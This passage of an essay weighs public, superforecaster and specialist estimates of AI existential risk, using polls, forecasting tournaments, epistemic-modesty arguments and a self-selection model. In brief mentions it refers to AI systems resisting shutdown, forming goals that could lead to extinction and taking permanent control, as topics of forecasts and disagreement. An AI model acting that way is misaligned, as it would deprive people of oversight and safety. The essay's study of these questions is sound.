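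The best defence of the public's ranking is that YouGov set no deadline. Over 100 million years, the chance of at least one such impact is about 63%, so a person who expects humanity to survive the next few centuries and then last for a very long time could sensibly choose an asteroid. But when Elsey and Moss set a deadline of 100 years, 25% of their British respondents still named an asteroid or another cosmic event, compared with 9% for AI. Respondents wrote down whatever came to mind, and asteroids are easy to think of.

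In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), the careers charity 80,000 Hours called some respondents' concerns in an earlier American poll "off base". It considered extinction from climate change not very likely, and extinction from an asteroid even less likely. The charity encourages people to work on AI risk, so it is hardly neutral about AI, but the asteroid impact rate comes from geology and astronomy. A specialist can use that rate to test the public's ranking without assuming anything about AI, as Christensen's Independence principle requires.

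The order also depends on the question and on who answers it. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were about each threat, 46% were concerned about AI and 37% about asteroids. In the 2025 poll, 21% of people under 30 chose AI and 13% chose an asteroid, while among people over 65, 11% chose AI and 24% chose an asteroid. The younger group's order fits the rate of asteroid impacts better, but that group was also the most likely to choose a zombie apocalypse.

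Grouping threats can also change the results. In a British survey, YouGov (2022) found that nuclear war topped the list of causes of extinction, with 43%. It also asked the same people whether an extinction event was more likely to come from technology, such as AI and nuclear weapons, or from the environment, such as climate change and asteroids. Only 27% said technology, and 51% said the environment. The two answers can be consistent, because the environment covers more of the listed threats. Still, each result alone would give a quite different impression of what the British public feared.

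As a ranking of probability over the next century, the list badly misplaces asteroids, the one danger on it with a fairly firm estimate for comparison. That makes it hard to treat the rest of the order as probability judgements. None of this is a reason for specialists to raise their estimates, because the public may have ranked asteroids above AI by overestimating asteroids rather than by underestimating AI.

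### Pandemics before and after Covid

Covid offers another check, because pollsters and the World Economic Forum had both asked about pandemics before it arrived. In 2016, 27% of Britons polled by YouGov chose a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction, which put it third, behind nuclear war (38%) and climate change (31%) and one point ahead of a meteor strike. By January 2022 the share had risen only to 30%, and a pandemic still ranked third.

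The public seem fairly sensible about pandemics. They took them seriously before Covid, when about three quarters wanted the government to have a plan for one. Afterwards, YouGov found that support had risen by 11 points to 84%. Covid was a strong reason to prepare for pandemics but a weak reason to expect one to cause extinction, and people seem to have distinguished between the two.

Some answers may still reflect respondents' personal danger. In 2022, 38% of Britons over 65 chose a pandemic, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 24, though extinction would kill both groups. Covid can't fully explain this gap, because older people were already more likely to choose a pandemic in 2016.

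Business and political leaders look worse. The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2020* on 15 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China. Its respondents had rated each risk from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next ten years and separately for its impact. Infectious diseases came tenth for impact and missed the top ten for likelihood, which included asset bubbles and data theft. The organisers were less complacent and gave a chapter to health systems under pressure.

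The leaders then quickly changed their minds. When the World Economic Forum surveyed business leaders again in the first half of 2020, infectious disease rose 28 places to second, according to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020). *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'* reports that it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood in the 2021 edition of the main report.

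This had happened before. Pandemics were among the top five risks for impact in the 2007 and 2008 editions, and infectious disease came second in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. By 2026 it had dropped out of the ten-year top ten again. The categories changed, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but the real chance of a pandemic in the next decade can't have risen and fallen that much. StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* quotes Børge Brende, the World Economic Forum's president: "It is human nature to feel most threatened by what feels closest."

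Covid alone gives specialists very little reason to conclude that leaders ignore a danger until it arrives, and that AI will be the next example. Suppose the leaders' ratings in 2019 amounted to a 15% chance of a severe pandemic within ten years, and that a well-informed judge would have said either 15% or 45%. Covid was three times as likely to happen if 45% was right. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be 75% confident that the leaders' estimate was too low. That leaves a 25% chance that the leaders judged the risk correctly and an unlikely event happened.

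Even that is too generous, because we picked the case after seeing the result. The World Economic Forum asked about 30 risks in that edition. In most decades, at least one danger from the bottom half of such a list will probably occur, and people will remember it and overlook the low-ranked dangers that didn't occur. A fair test would score all of them. The constant changes in infectious disease's rank are better evidence, since they don't depend on how one event turned out, and they suggest that elite rankings mostly follow recent news.

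### How the answer format changes the estimate

Asking for a probability avoids the problems with rankings, but an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how fragile lay probabilities can be. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%, close to the 3% that AI experts gave in an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute.

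In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It also showed them ten reference points, such as the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The medians collapsed:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
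|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The change of format lowered the typical answer for AI by more than 13 in log odds. The gap between a specialist at 10% and a member of the public at 1% is 2.4, less than a fifth of that.

The institute changed both the reference points and the wording, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference. The reference points probably mattered a great deal. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a lightning death will look for odds below 1 in 300,000, whereas someone who answers in percentages may feel that 1% is as low as the scale goes. The wording could have contributed too. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming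 than "5%", so they may choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same level of alarm. That effect alone could hardly produce a factor of 600,000.

Starting figures also influenced people's estimates in the 1978 study of causes of death. The group given 50,000 motor vehicle deaths as a starting figure generally made higher estimates than the group given 1,000 electrocutions, but never by more than a factor of about five and a half. People knew something about tornadoes and heart disease, which limited how much the starting figure changed their answers. Most people apparently had no similar knowledge about extinction.

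The ratio between the two answers changed much less between formats than the answers themselves did. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for extinction from any cause in one format and half of it in the other. People may have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other threats but almost no sense of how large any of these risks is. That would count slightly in favour of rankings, which need only the comparison. But the asteroid result is a reason to doubt the comparisons too.

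A specialist who wanted to move towards the public would move by very different amounts depending on which figure they used. For a specialist at 10%, the public's 2% is mild disagreement, while 1 in 30 million is an almost total rejection. The list of tiny probabilities could have pulled the second answer down, just as the percentage scale could have pulled the first one up. So although the reference points may have made people think harder, that isn't enough reason to treat the second figure as the public's true opinion.

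Specialists may be affected too. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought through their views, and among superforecasters, the forecasters with the best records, who are more used to handling probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of 600.

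AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two versions should have produced matching forecasts, but didn't on any of the prediction questions. So specialists who dismiss the public's numbers because they depend on the format should want to know how far their own 10% estimate would move if they were asked for it as "1 in X".

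### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of extinction because many of them resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly collects such forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the panel's forecasts and several other forecasts with 18 months of results.

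Nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in early 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. But he also scored his own forecasts, and several were badly wrong.

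The panel was asked what share of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, AI would solve by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 32%, which was higher than most participants' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

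Forecasts about AI use and revenue were also too low, though by less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached a yearly rate of $100 billion by July.

AI researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major one by the end of 2027.

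These results suggest that low public estimates of AI risk may rest partly on a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving. They are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts implies, because the errors shared a cause and are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and that he often put his own forecasts halfway between the two. The faster progress continued, so anyone who had bet on the older trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together.

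The same caution applies to forecasters who were right. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of specialists that describes an unusually fast and dangerous rise of AI, was among the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described, and its figure for the largest AI company's revenue was too low. This is a success for people who worry about AI, but some of them would have expected fast progress in any period and happened to be right in this one.

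### From progress to catastrophe

Suppose, to keep things simple, that an AI catastrophe can happen only if people build AI far more capable than themselves. Its probability is then

P(catastrophe) = P(such AI) × P(catastrophe, given such AI).

Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first factor. A member of the public might give such AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall estimate of 1%. If recent progress persuades them to raise the 20% to 90%, their overall estimate rises to 4.5%, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap in log odds between them and a specialist whose estimate is 10%.

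Someone else might already be 90% sure that such AI is coming but think that people would keep control of it in almost every case. Their estimate could also be 1%, and the FrontierMath scores would give them little reason to change it. Both people would give the same answer in a poll. A specialist could fairly discount the first person's 1% because of the record on AI progress, but would need another reason to discount the second person's.

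Fast progress might also affect the second factor, though it isn't clear in which direction. It leaves less time to prepare but provides better tools for finding flaws in AI systems. Comparing forecasts with benchmark scores doesn't measure either effect.

Forecasters did much better on what AI would do to the economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. People who know little about AI may still have a good sense of how slowly companies and governments change, which would bear on whether society could contain a dangerous system. But "no large change yet" is an easy forecast to get right. Someone who makes it every year will have an excellent record until a large change happens, such as an existential catastrophe.

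*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that forecasting tournaments rely on quick, clear feedback, but that feedback on existential risk is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. For example, a FrontierMath score is a poor proxy for whether people will still be in control in 2060, even though it is a good one for AI's mathematical ability in 2030. This limits how much the public's wrong forecasts of AI progress count against its view of the risk, and how much specialists' correct forecasts count in favor of theirs.

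## What outsiders conclude after studying the specialists' arguments

A poll mostly records what people think about AI before they have seen the specialists' case. Outsiders who have studied that case offer a better comparison. If their estimates end up close to the specialists', the public's low estimates probably reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, but if they stay far lower, specialists can't attribute the gap to unfamiliarity.

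### What trustworthy people would believe

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposes a standard for deciding when to disagree with most people, which is that you should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and wanted to be accurate. Beckstead calls their way of reasoning elite common sense. Members must be trustworthy by signs that many people would accept, such as success in science or business, because people who impress you personally tend to share your blind spots. As a rough guide to who belongs, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

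Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, E the specialist's evidence, and P′ the coalition's probabilities. Beckstead recommends that the specialist adopt P′(H | E), the coalition's probability for H given that evidence, rather than P′(H), its current opinion. This recommendation has the same form as Elga's rule about the forecaster who doesn't know that you have seeded the clouds.

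Suppose the coalition now gives H a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A specialist starts from the same odds but thinks the evidence from AI research is 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, which raises the odds to 11 to 99 and the probability to 10%. After careful study, the coalition would judge the same evidence to be only five times as likely, giving odds of 5 to 99 and a probability of about 4.8%. Under Beckstead's standard, the specialist should adopt 4.8%, because the standard covers how to weigh the evidence as well as where to start.

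In practice, nobody can look up P′(H | E), so Beckstead suggests trying to convince a wide range of impressive people. Winning an argument with them isn't enough. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue an ordinary high-school student about evolution, and the student would still be right not to change their mind. Beckstead also gives people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. Villagers in Java treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes, then feeding them the rest of the liver. The villagers thought the drops were the cure, but it was the vitamin A in the liver the children ate that treated the condition. Similarly, a business leader who can't rebut an argument about misaligned AI may still have a sound sense of how seriously to take it.

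In the discussion of the essay, the programmer Wei Dai objected with the example of Blu-ray copy protection. The companies behind the discs spent millions of dollars on a system that an industry analyst expected to last ten years. Hackers broke it about a month after the first discs that used it went on sale. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants had no reason to tell the companies. The executives should have asked whether they would have heard the same reassurance if the system were easy to break. Beckstead replied that elite common sense had simply given the wrong answer in this case, and that the executives may have had no better source.

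Beckstead admits that the standard works less well when people won't consider an argument carefully. He also expects people to try harder when mistakes would soon have consequences for them, which is rarely true of opinions about human extinction. A survey respondent faces no consequences for a careless answer. Applying the standard to AI therefore requires outsiders who have the specialists' evidence and a reason to take it seriously.

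Beckstead had already guessed in 2013 that if the people whose views make up elite common sense knew more about the online communities that discussed such risks, they would take those communities more seriously, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' unusual views.

### The dispute over modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives a person's own judgement even less weight. Lewis argues that your conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally good judge, and that where experts agree, you should adopt their view whatever you think of the arguments.

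Lewis imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed a tree at length. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows how good Adam and Beatrice are at judging them, so he says 60%. Over thousands of trees, Oliver will be more accurate on average than either of them. If Adam stayed above 60% because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he already used them to reach 80%.

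People who reject an expert consensus often point to a bias among the experts. Lewis says they also need to show why their own judgment is better, since they may share the bias, or the experts may know enough to be more accurate despite it. Lewis advises anyone with a new argument to predict how much it would change the experts' views, then publish it and find out. Beckstead gives similar advice.

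Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacked this kind of modesty in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Yudkowsky thinks you should judge your own reliability using everything you know about it, including your particular methods. Modest people, in Yudkowsky's account, place themselves in a very broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and assume that they are no better than its average member. Nearly everyone who has believed they were far more intelligent than anyone else has been wrong, and many were patients in psychiatric hospitals. A machine that really was far more intelligent than any human would have to conclude, if it were modest in this way, that it was probably a patient too.

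In the discussion of his essay, Lewis replies that Yudkowsky's case requires both that expert groups fail often enough for a careful amateur to beat them and that the amateur can tell when this has happened. Only a good track record could support the second claim, and Lewis finds the examples in Yudkowsky's book weak. Yudkowsky had taken the argument in one, about the Bank of Japan, from a recognised authority, and another was a medical treatment that one person had tried. But although Lewis severely criticises the overconfidence of Yudkowsky's community, he credits it with one big win, AI, where he thought it had been ahead of the experts.

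The best reply to Lewis is that modesty still requires your own judgement, because you have to decide who the experts are. He himself discusses the example of astronomers who dismissed space travel as infeasible. They agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but they knew little about whether an engine could produce it. Someone who deferred to the astronomers would have chosen the wrong experts on the question that mattered.

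The choice of experts matters just as much for AI. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of about 5%, while the leaders in existential-risk work gave 25% for existential catastrophe from any cause. Lewis accepts that weighing these groups against each other comes close to judging the question yourself. When experts are deeply divided, he recommends having little confidence in any answer, which would count against a firm 0.1% as well as a firm 90%.

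Lewis also suggests keeping two numbers, one based on your own reading of the evidence and another that takes other people's opinions into account. Suppose a specialist thinks the evidence supports 20% but publishes 10% out of respect for people who disagree. If a reader averages that 10% with the estimates of the people who disagree, those people's opinions count twice. It is more useful for specialists to publish the estimate based on their own reading and use the adjusted one when deciding what to do.

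### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing Beckstead's standard in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war and other threats to humanity gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons and then tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasts of extinction, so they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

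The superforecasters have a better claim than survey respondents to be the kind of people Beckstead had in mind. They had proved their accuracy in public, they spent months on the questions, and they could read the experts' arguments. These are the median probabilities they and the relevant experts gave for extinction by 2100, from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks* and the discussion below it:

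| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

Both groups put AI well above nuclear war, which reverses the order in the public polls. The superforecasters' figure for AI was about five times their figure for nuclear war, and their figure for extinction from engineered pathogens was lower still, at 0.01%. So anyone who cites the superforecasters to show that specialists overestimate the risk from AI can't also cite them to support the public's ranking.

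In absolute terms, though, the superforecasters disagreed strongly with the specialists. In log odds, their 0.38% is 3.4 below a specialist's 10%, while a member of the public who says 1% is 2.4 below. The tournament's AI experts also gave estimates well below 10%. These forecasts cover only extinction, and many specialists would want to add the chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

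*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument. The debate had practical problems, so this may not mean that the superforecasters understood the arguments and found them weak. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week to arrive. Another wanted to talk by video because they couldn't remember changing their mind in a slow exchange of written comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also volunteers and may not be typical of their fields.

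Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. The organisers wanted to find out whether this skill predicts accuracy about the distant future. If it does, the result is evidence for the lower estimates, but nobody will know whether it does for decades.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would resolve sooner. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad,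 a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

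Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 to 3.7 for each of the four results. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to 1. But all four came from the same general advance in language models, so the real figure is much closer to the ratio for a single result.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the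 truth only on AI. This is a reason to be careful about crediting the AI experts with special insight, since people may expect a lot from the technology they study.

Across all questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. This is some of the most direct evidence that the public are not the specialists' peers, although it covers only short-term questions.

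Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. If the superforecasters gave lower estimates because they were better judges, we might expect the most accurate participants to give the lowest estimates, but they gave neither the lowest nor the highest. The test is weak, because participants differed little in accuracy and the 38 questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons. Someone who was right about AI but wrong about hydrogen could end up with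 an average score.

Some forecasters with outstanding records give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. In the discussion of the tournament announcement, one commenter cites the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus, but admits that the sample is tiny and the choice of examples may be biased. Still, these examples show that strong forecasters don't always give very low estimates.

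### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more discussion. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, all of them experts. It found the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material and debated online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

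At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only from 5.8 to 5.3 in log odds, so the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

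Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them explained that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three had learned something about how society might respond, but hadn't decided that the sceptics were right about AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute found four main points of disagreement:

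- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The two groups also differed in their general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived in the past. As humans spread across the world, many of the large mammals on most continents died out. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

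The participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was about tests that METR, then called ARC Evals, would run to see whether AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, such as by resisting shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about things nobody will observe by 2030, or how to interpret them.

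Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since people whose judgement you trust usually have a reason for changing their minds. It also means that the 11 estimates in each group may amount to far fewer than 11 independent opinions.

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The gap in log odds was about 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap on existential catastrophe by 2100.

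The institute changed the period and the outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell which change brought the groups together. A sceptic might believe that extinction is coming but will take centuries, or that AI will make people miserable without killing them. Either way, the sceptics didn't think AI was harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The project's definition of existential catastrophe probably also widened the gap. Apart from extinction, it included only a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive and fairly rich, which many specialists would call an existential catastrophe. One reader of the report said they mostly agreed with the concerned group about extremely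 bad outcomes, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly with the concerned group, so the 0.12% is also not a typical informed outsider's estimate. The study shows that examining the arguments carefully doesn't always change a sceptic's mind, but it doesn't measure how many outsiders would be sceptics after doing so.

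### A public talk at Harvard

People new to the arguments can react quite differently. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger from advanced AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

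Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare what people thought before and after. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely without interference. They chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average from about 50% to 57%. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

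| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved up the most, and none of the self-described experts moved up. Only two experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in that group may be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections Kestin raised. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already taken the arguments into account, which would be a case of screening off.

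The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates were far above those of other groups even before it began. People who thought the idea was silly probably did not attend. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and add that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, though the survey was anonymous.

The Harvard study had no control group, and the paper doesn't list this as a limitation. Without one, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a persuasive speaker, or of answering the same questions twice. A good comparison would have been a second audience, chosen in the same way, that heard an equally skilled speaker argue that AI will stay under control. If newcomers in that audience had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would show only that newcomers tend to move towards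 the speaker's view.

The paper also reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that people were more likely to move up than down, over the hypothesis that both were equally likely. This is strong evidence that participants' opinions moved up, but not that AI is dangerous.

The Harvard newcomers heard about an hour of argument, mostly from one side, while the sceptics in the 2023 project spent 80 hours on both sides and barely changed their views. The two groups were too different to show whether the case for alarm impresses people at first and then fails under scrutiny. The sceptics had already decided against the case when they were recruited, whereas the Harvard audience had come to hear it.

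### Why informed outsiders stayed lower

Superforecasters gave much lower estimates than experts in the tournament, and the sceptics' estimates in the later project were still much lower after weeks of discussion. Either the specialists overestimate the risk, or the outsiders rely on base rates (how often similar things have happened before) that don't fit a new technology.

The nuclear estimates give some support to the view that specialists overestimate risk. In the tournament, the experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so unfamiliar technology can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps experts on any danger tend to exaggerate it. But the ratios would also be similar if superforecasters underestimated every kind of extinction, and a good record on elections and prices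 wouldn't reveal that error. There is no known rate of nuclear extinction to check either group's estimate against.

A rough calculation from base rates can give a very low figure. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. When something has never happened in n trials, a standard rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at 1/(n + 2), which gives about 0.03% for extinction in the next century. The sceptics' 0.12% is only four times as high, although AI is supposed to be one of the largest dangers humanity has ever faced.

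The trouble with such a low figure is that it requires great confidence in the base rate. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group has the better comparison, and that people will stand to advanced AI as large mammals once stood to people. Suppose also that, if so, a catastrophe by 2100 has a probability of 40%. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be at least

0.05 × 40% = 2%.

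To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic would have to give the comparison a probability of 0.3% or less. Some sceptics might accept that, on the grounds that long theoretical arguments about the future have nearly always been wrong. But they would then be at least 99.7% sure that the comparison fails, and it is hard to justify that much confidence by pointing out that the question is uncertain.

The superforecasters' record on AI progress is also a reason to doubt the outsiders' base rates. A main reason the sceptics gave low estimates was that very capable AI might take a long time to arrive, and they should now give that reason less weight.

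That correction still doesn't bring the sceptics close to the specialists, because it mainly affects whether such AI will arrive. If a sceptic's 0.12% estimate in 2023 rested entirely on a 10% chance that AI would far surpass people by 2100, raising that chance to 90% would lift the estimate only to about 1.1%. Most of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group's 20% must come from other disagreements about AI's goals, the difficulty of killing everyone and society's response. Those disagreements remain despite the benchmark scores and hours of debate.

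The outsiders' estimates were therefore probably too low in 2022 and 2023, partly because they misjudged how fast AI would advance. This doesn't show that the specialists were right about the rest. Beckstead's standard requires outsiders to judge the specialists' present evidence, which includes several years of AI progress that the superforecasters had not seen. If the superforecasters studied the case again, they would probably give more than 0.38%, but nothing in these studies suggests that most would go as high as 10%.

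## Self-selection and insularity among specialists

People who study the case for an AI catastrophe and find it convincing have a good reason to work on the problem and become specialists, while those who find it weak return to their own fields. Over time, specialists will give higher estimates than informed outsiders, even if both groups read the same papers and understood them equally well.

Self-selection occurs when people enter a field because they already hold a belief, and others later cite the field as support for that belief. Insularity develops after people join, when members mostly hear one another or discount outside critics. Either can happen without the other. Skydivers are self-selected for a low fear of heights but are not cut off from other people. An Antarctic station crew chosen by lottery would arrive with no particular belief in common but might share several by the end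 of the winter.

Selection can distort a survey of a field even if every member reasons perfectly well. Insularity can make the members' reasoning worse.

### A model of who joins

A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect of selection can be. In the model, a large group of people have all studied the same evidence about AI. They are equally good judges, but they disagree somewhat because weighing the evidence takes judgement. Their log odds follow a bell curve with a mean of −3.89 (a probability of 2%) and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of them give estimates between 0.5% and 8%.

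Now the most worried tenth become specialists, and nobody else does. In a bell curve, the top tenth lie on average 1.755 standard deviations above the centre, so the specialists' average log odds are

−3.89 + 1.5 × 1.755 = −1.26,

or a probability of about 22%. A survey of the field would find an estimate 11 times as high as the whole group's, though nobody has learned anything new.

The result depends on how strict the selection is and on how much people disagreed to begin with:

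| Who becomes a specialist | Specialists' estimate if the standard deviation is 0.75 | Specialists' estimate if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 2% |
| The most worried half | 3.6% | 6% |
| The most worried tenth | 7% | 22% |
| The most worried hundredth | 13% | 53% |

So selection matters most on questions where well-informed people differ widely, and AI catastrophe is certainly one of those.

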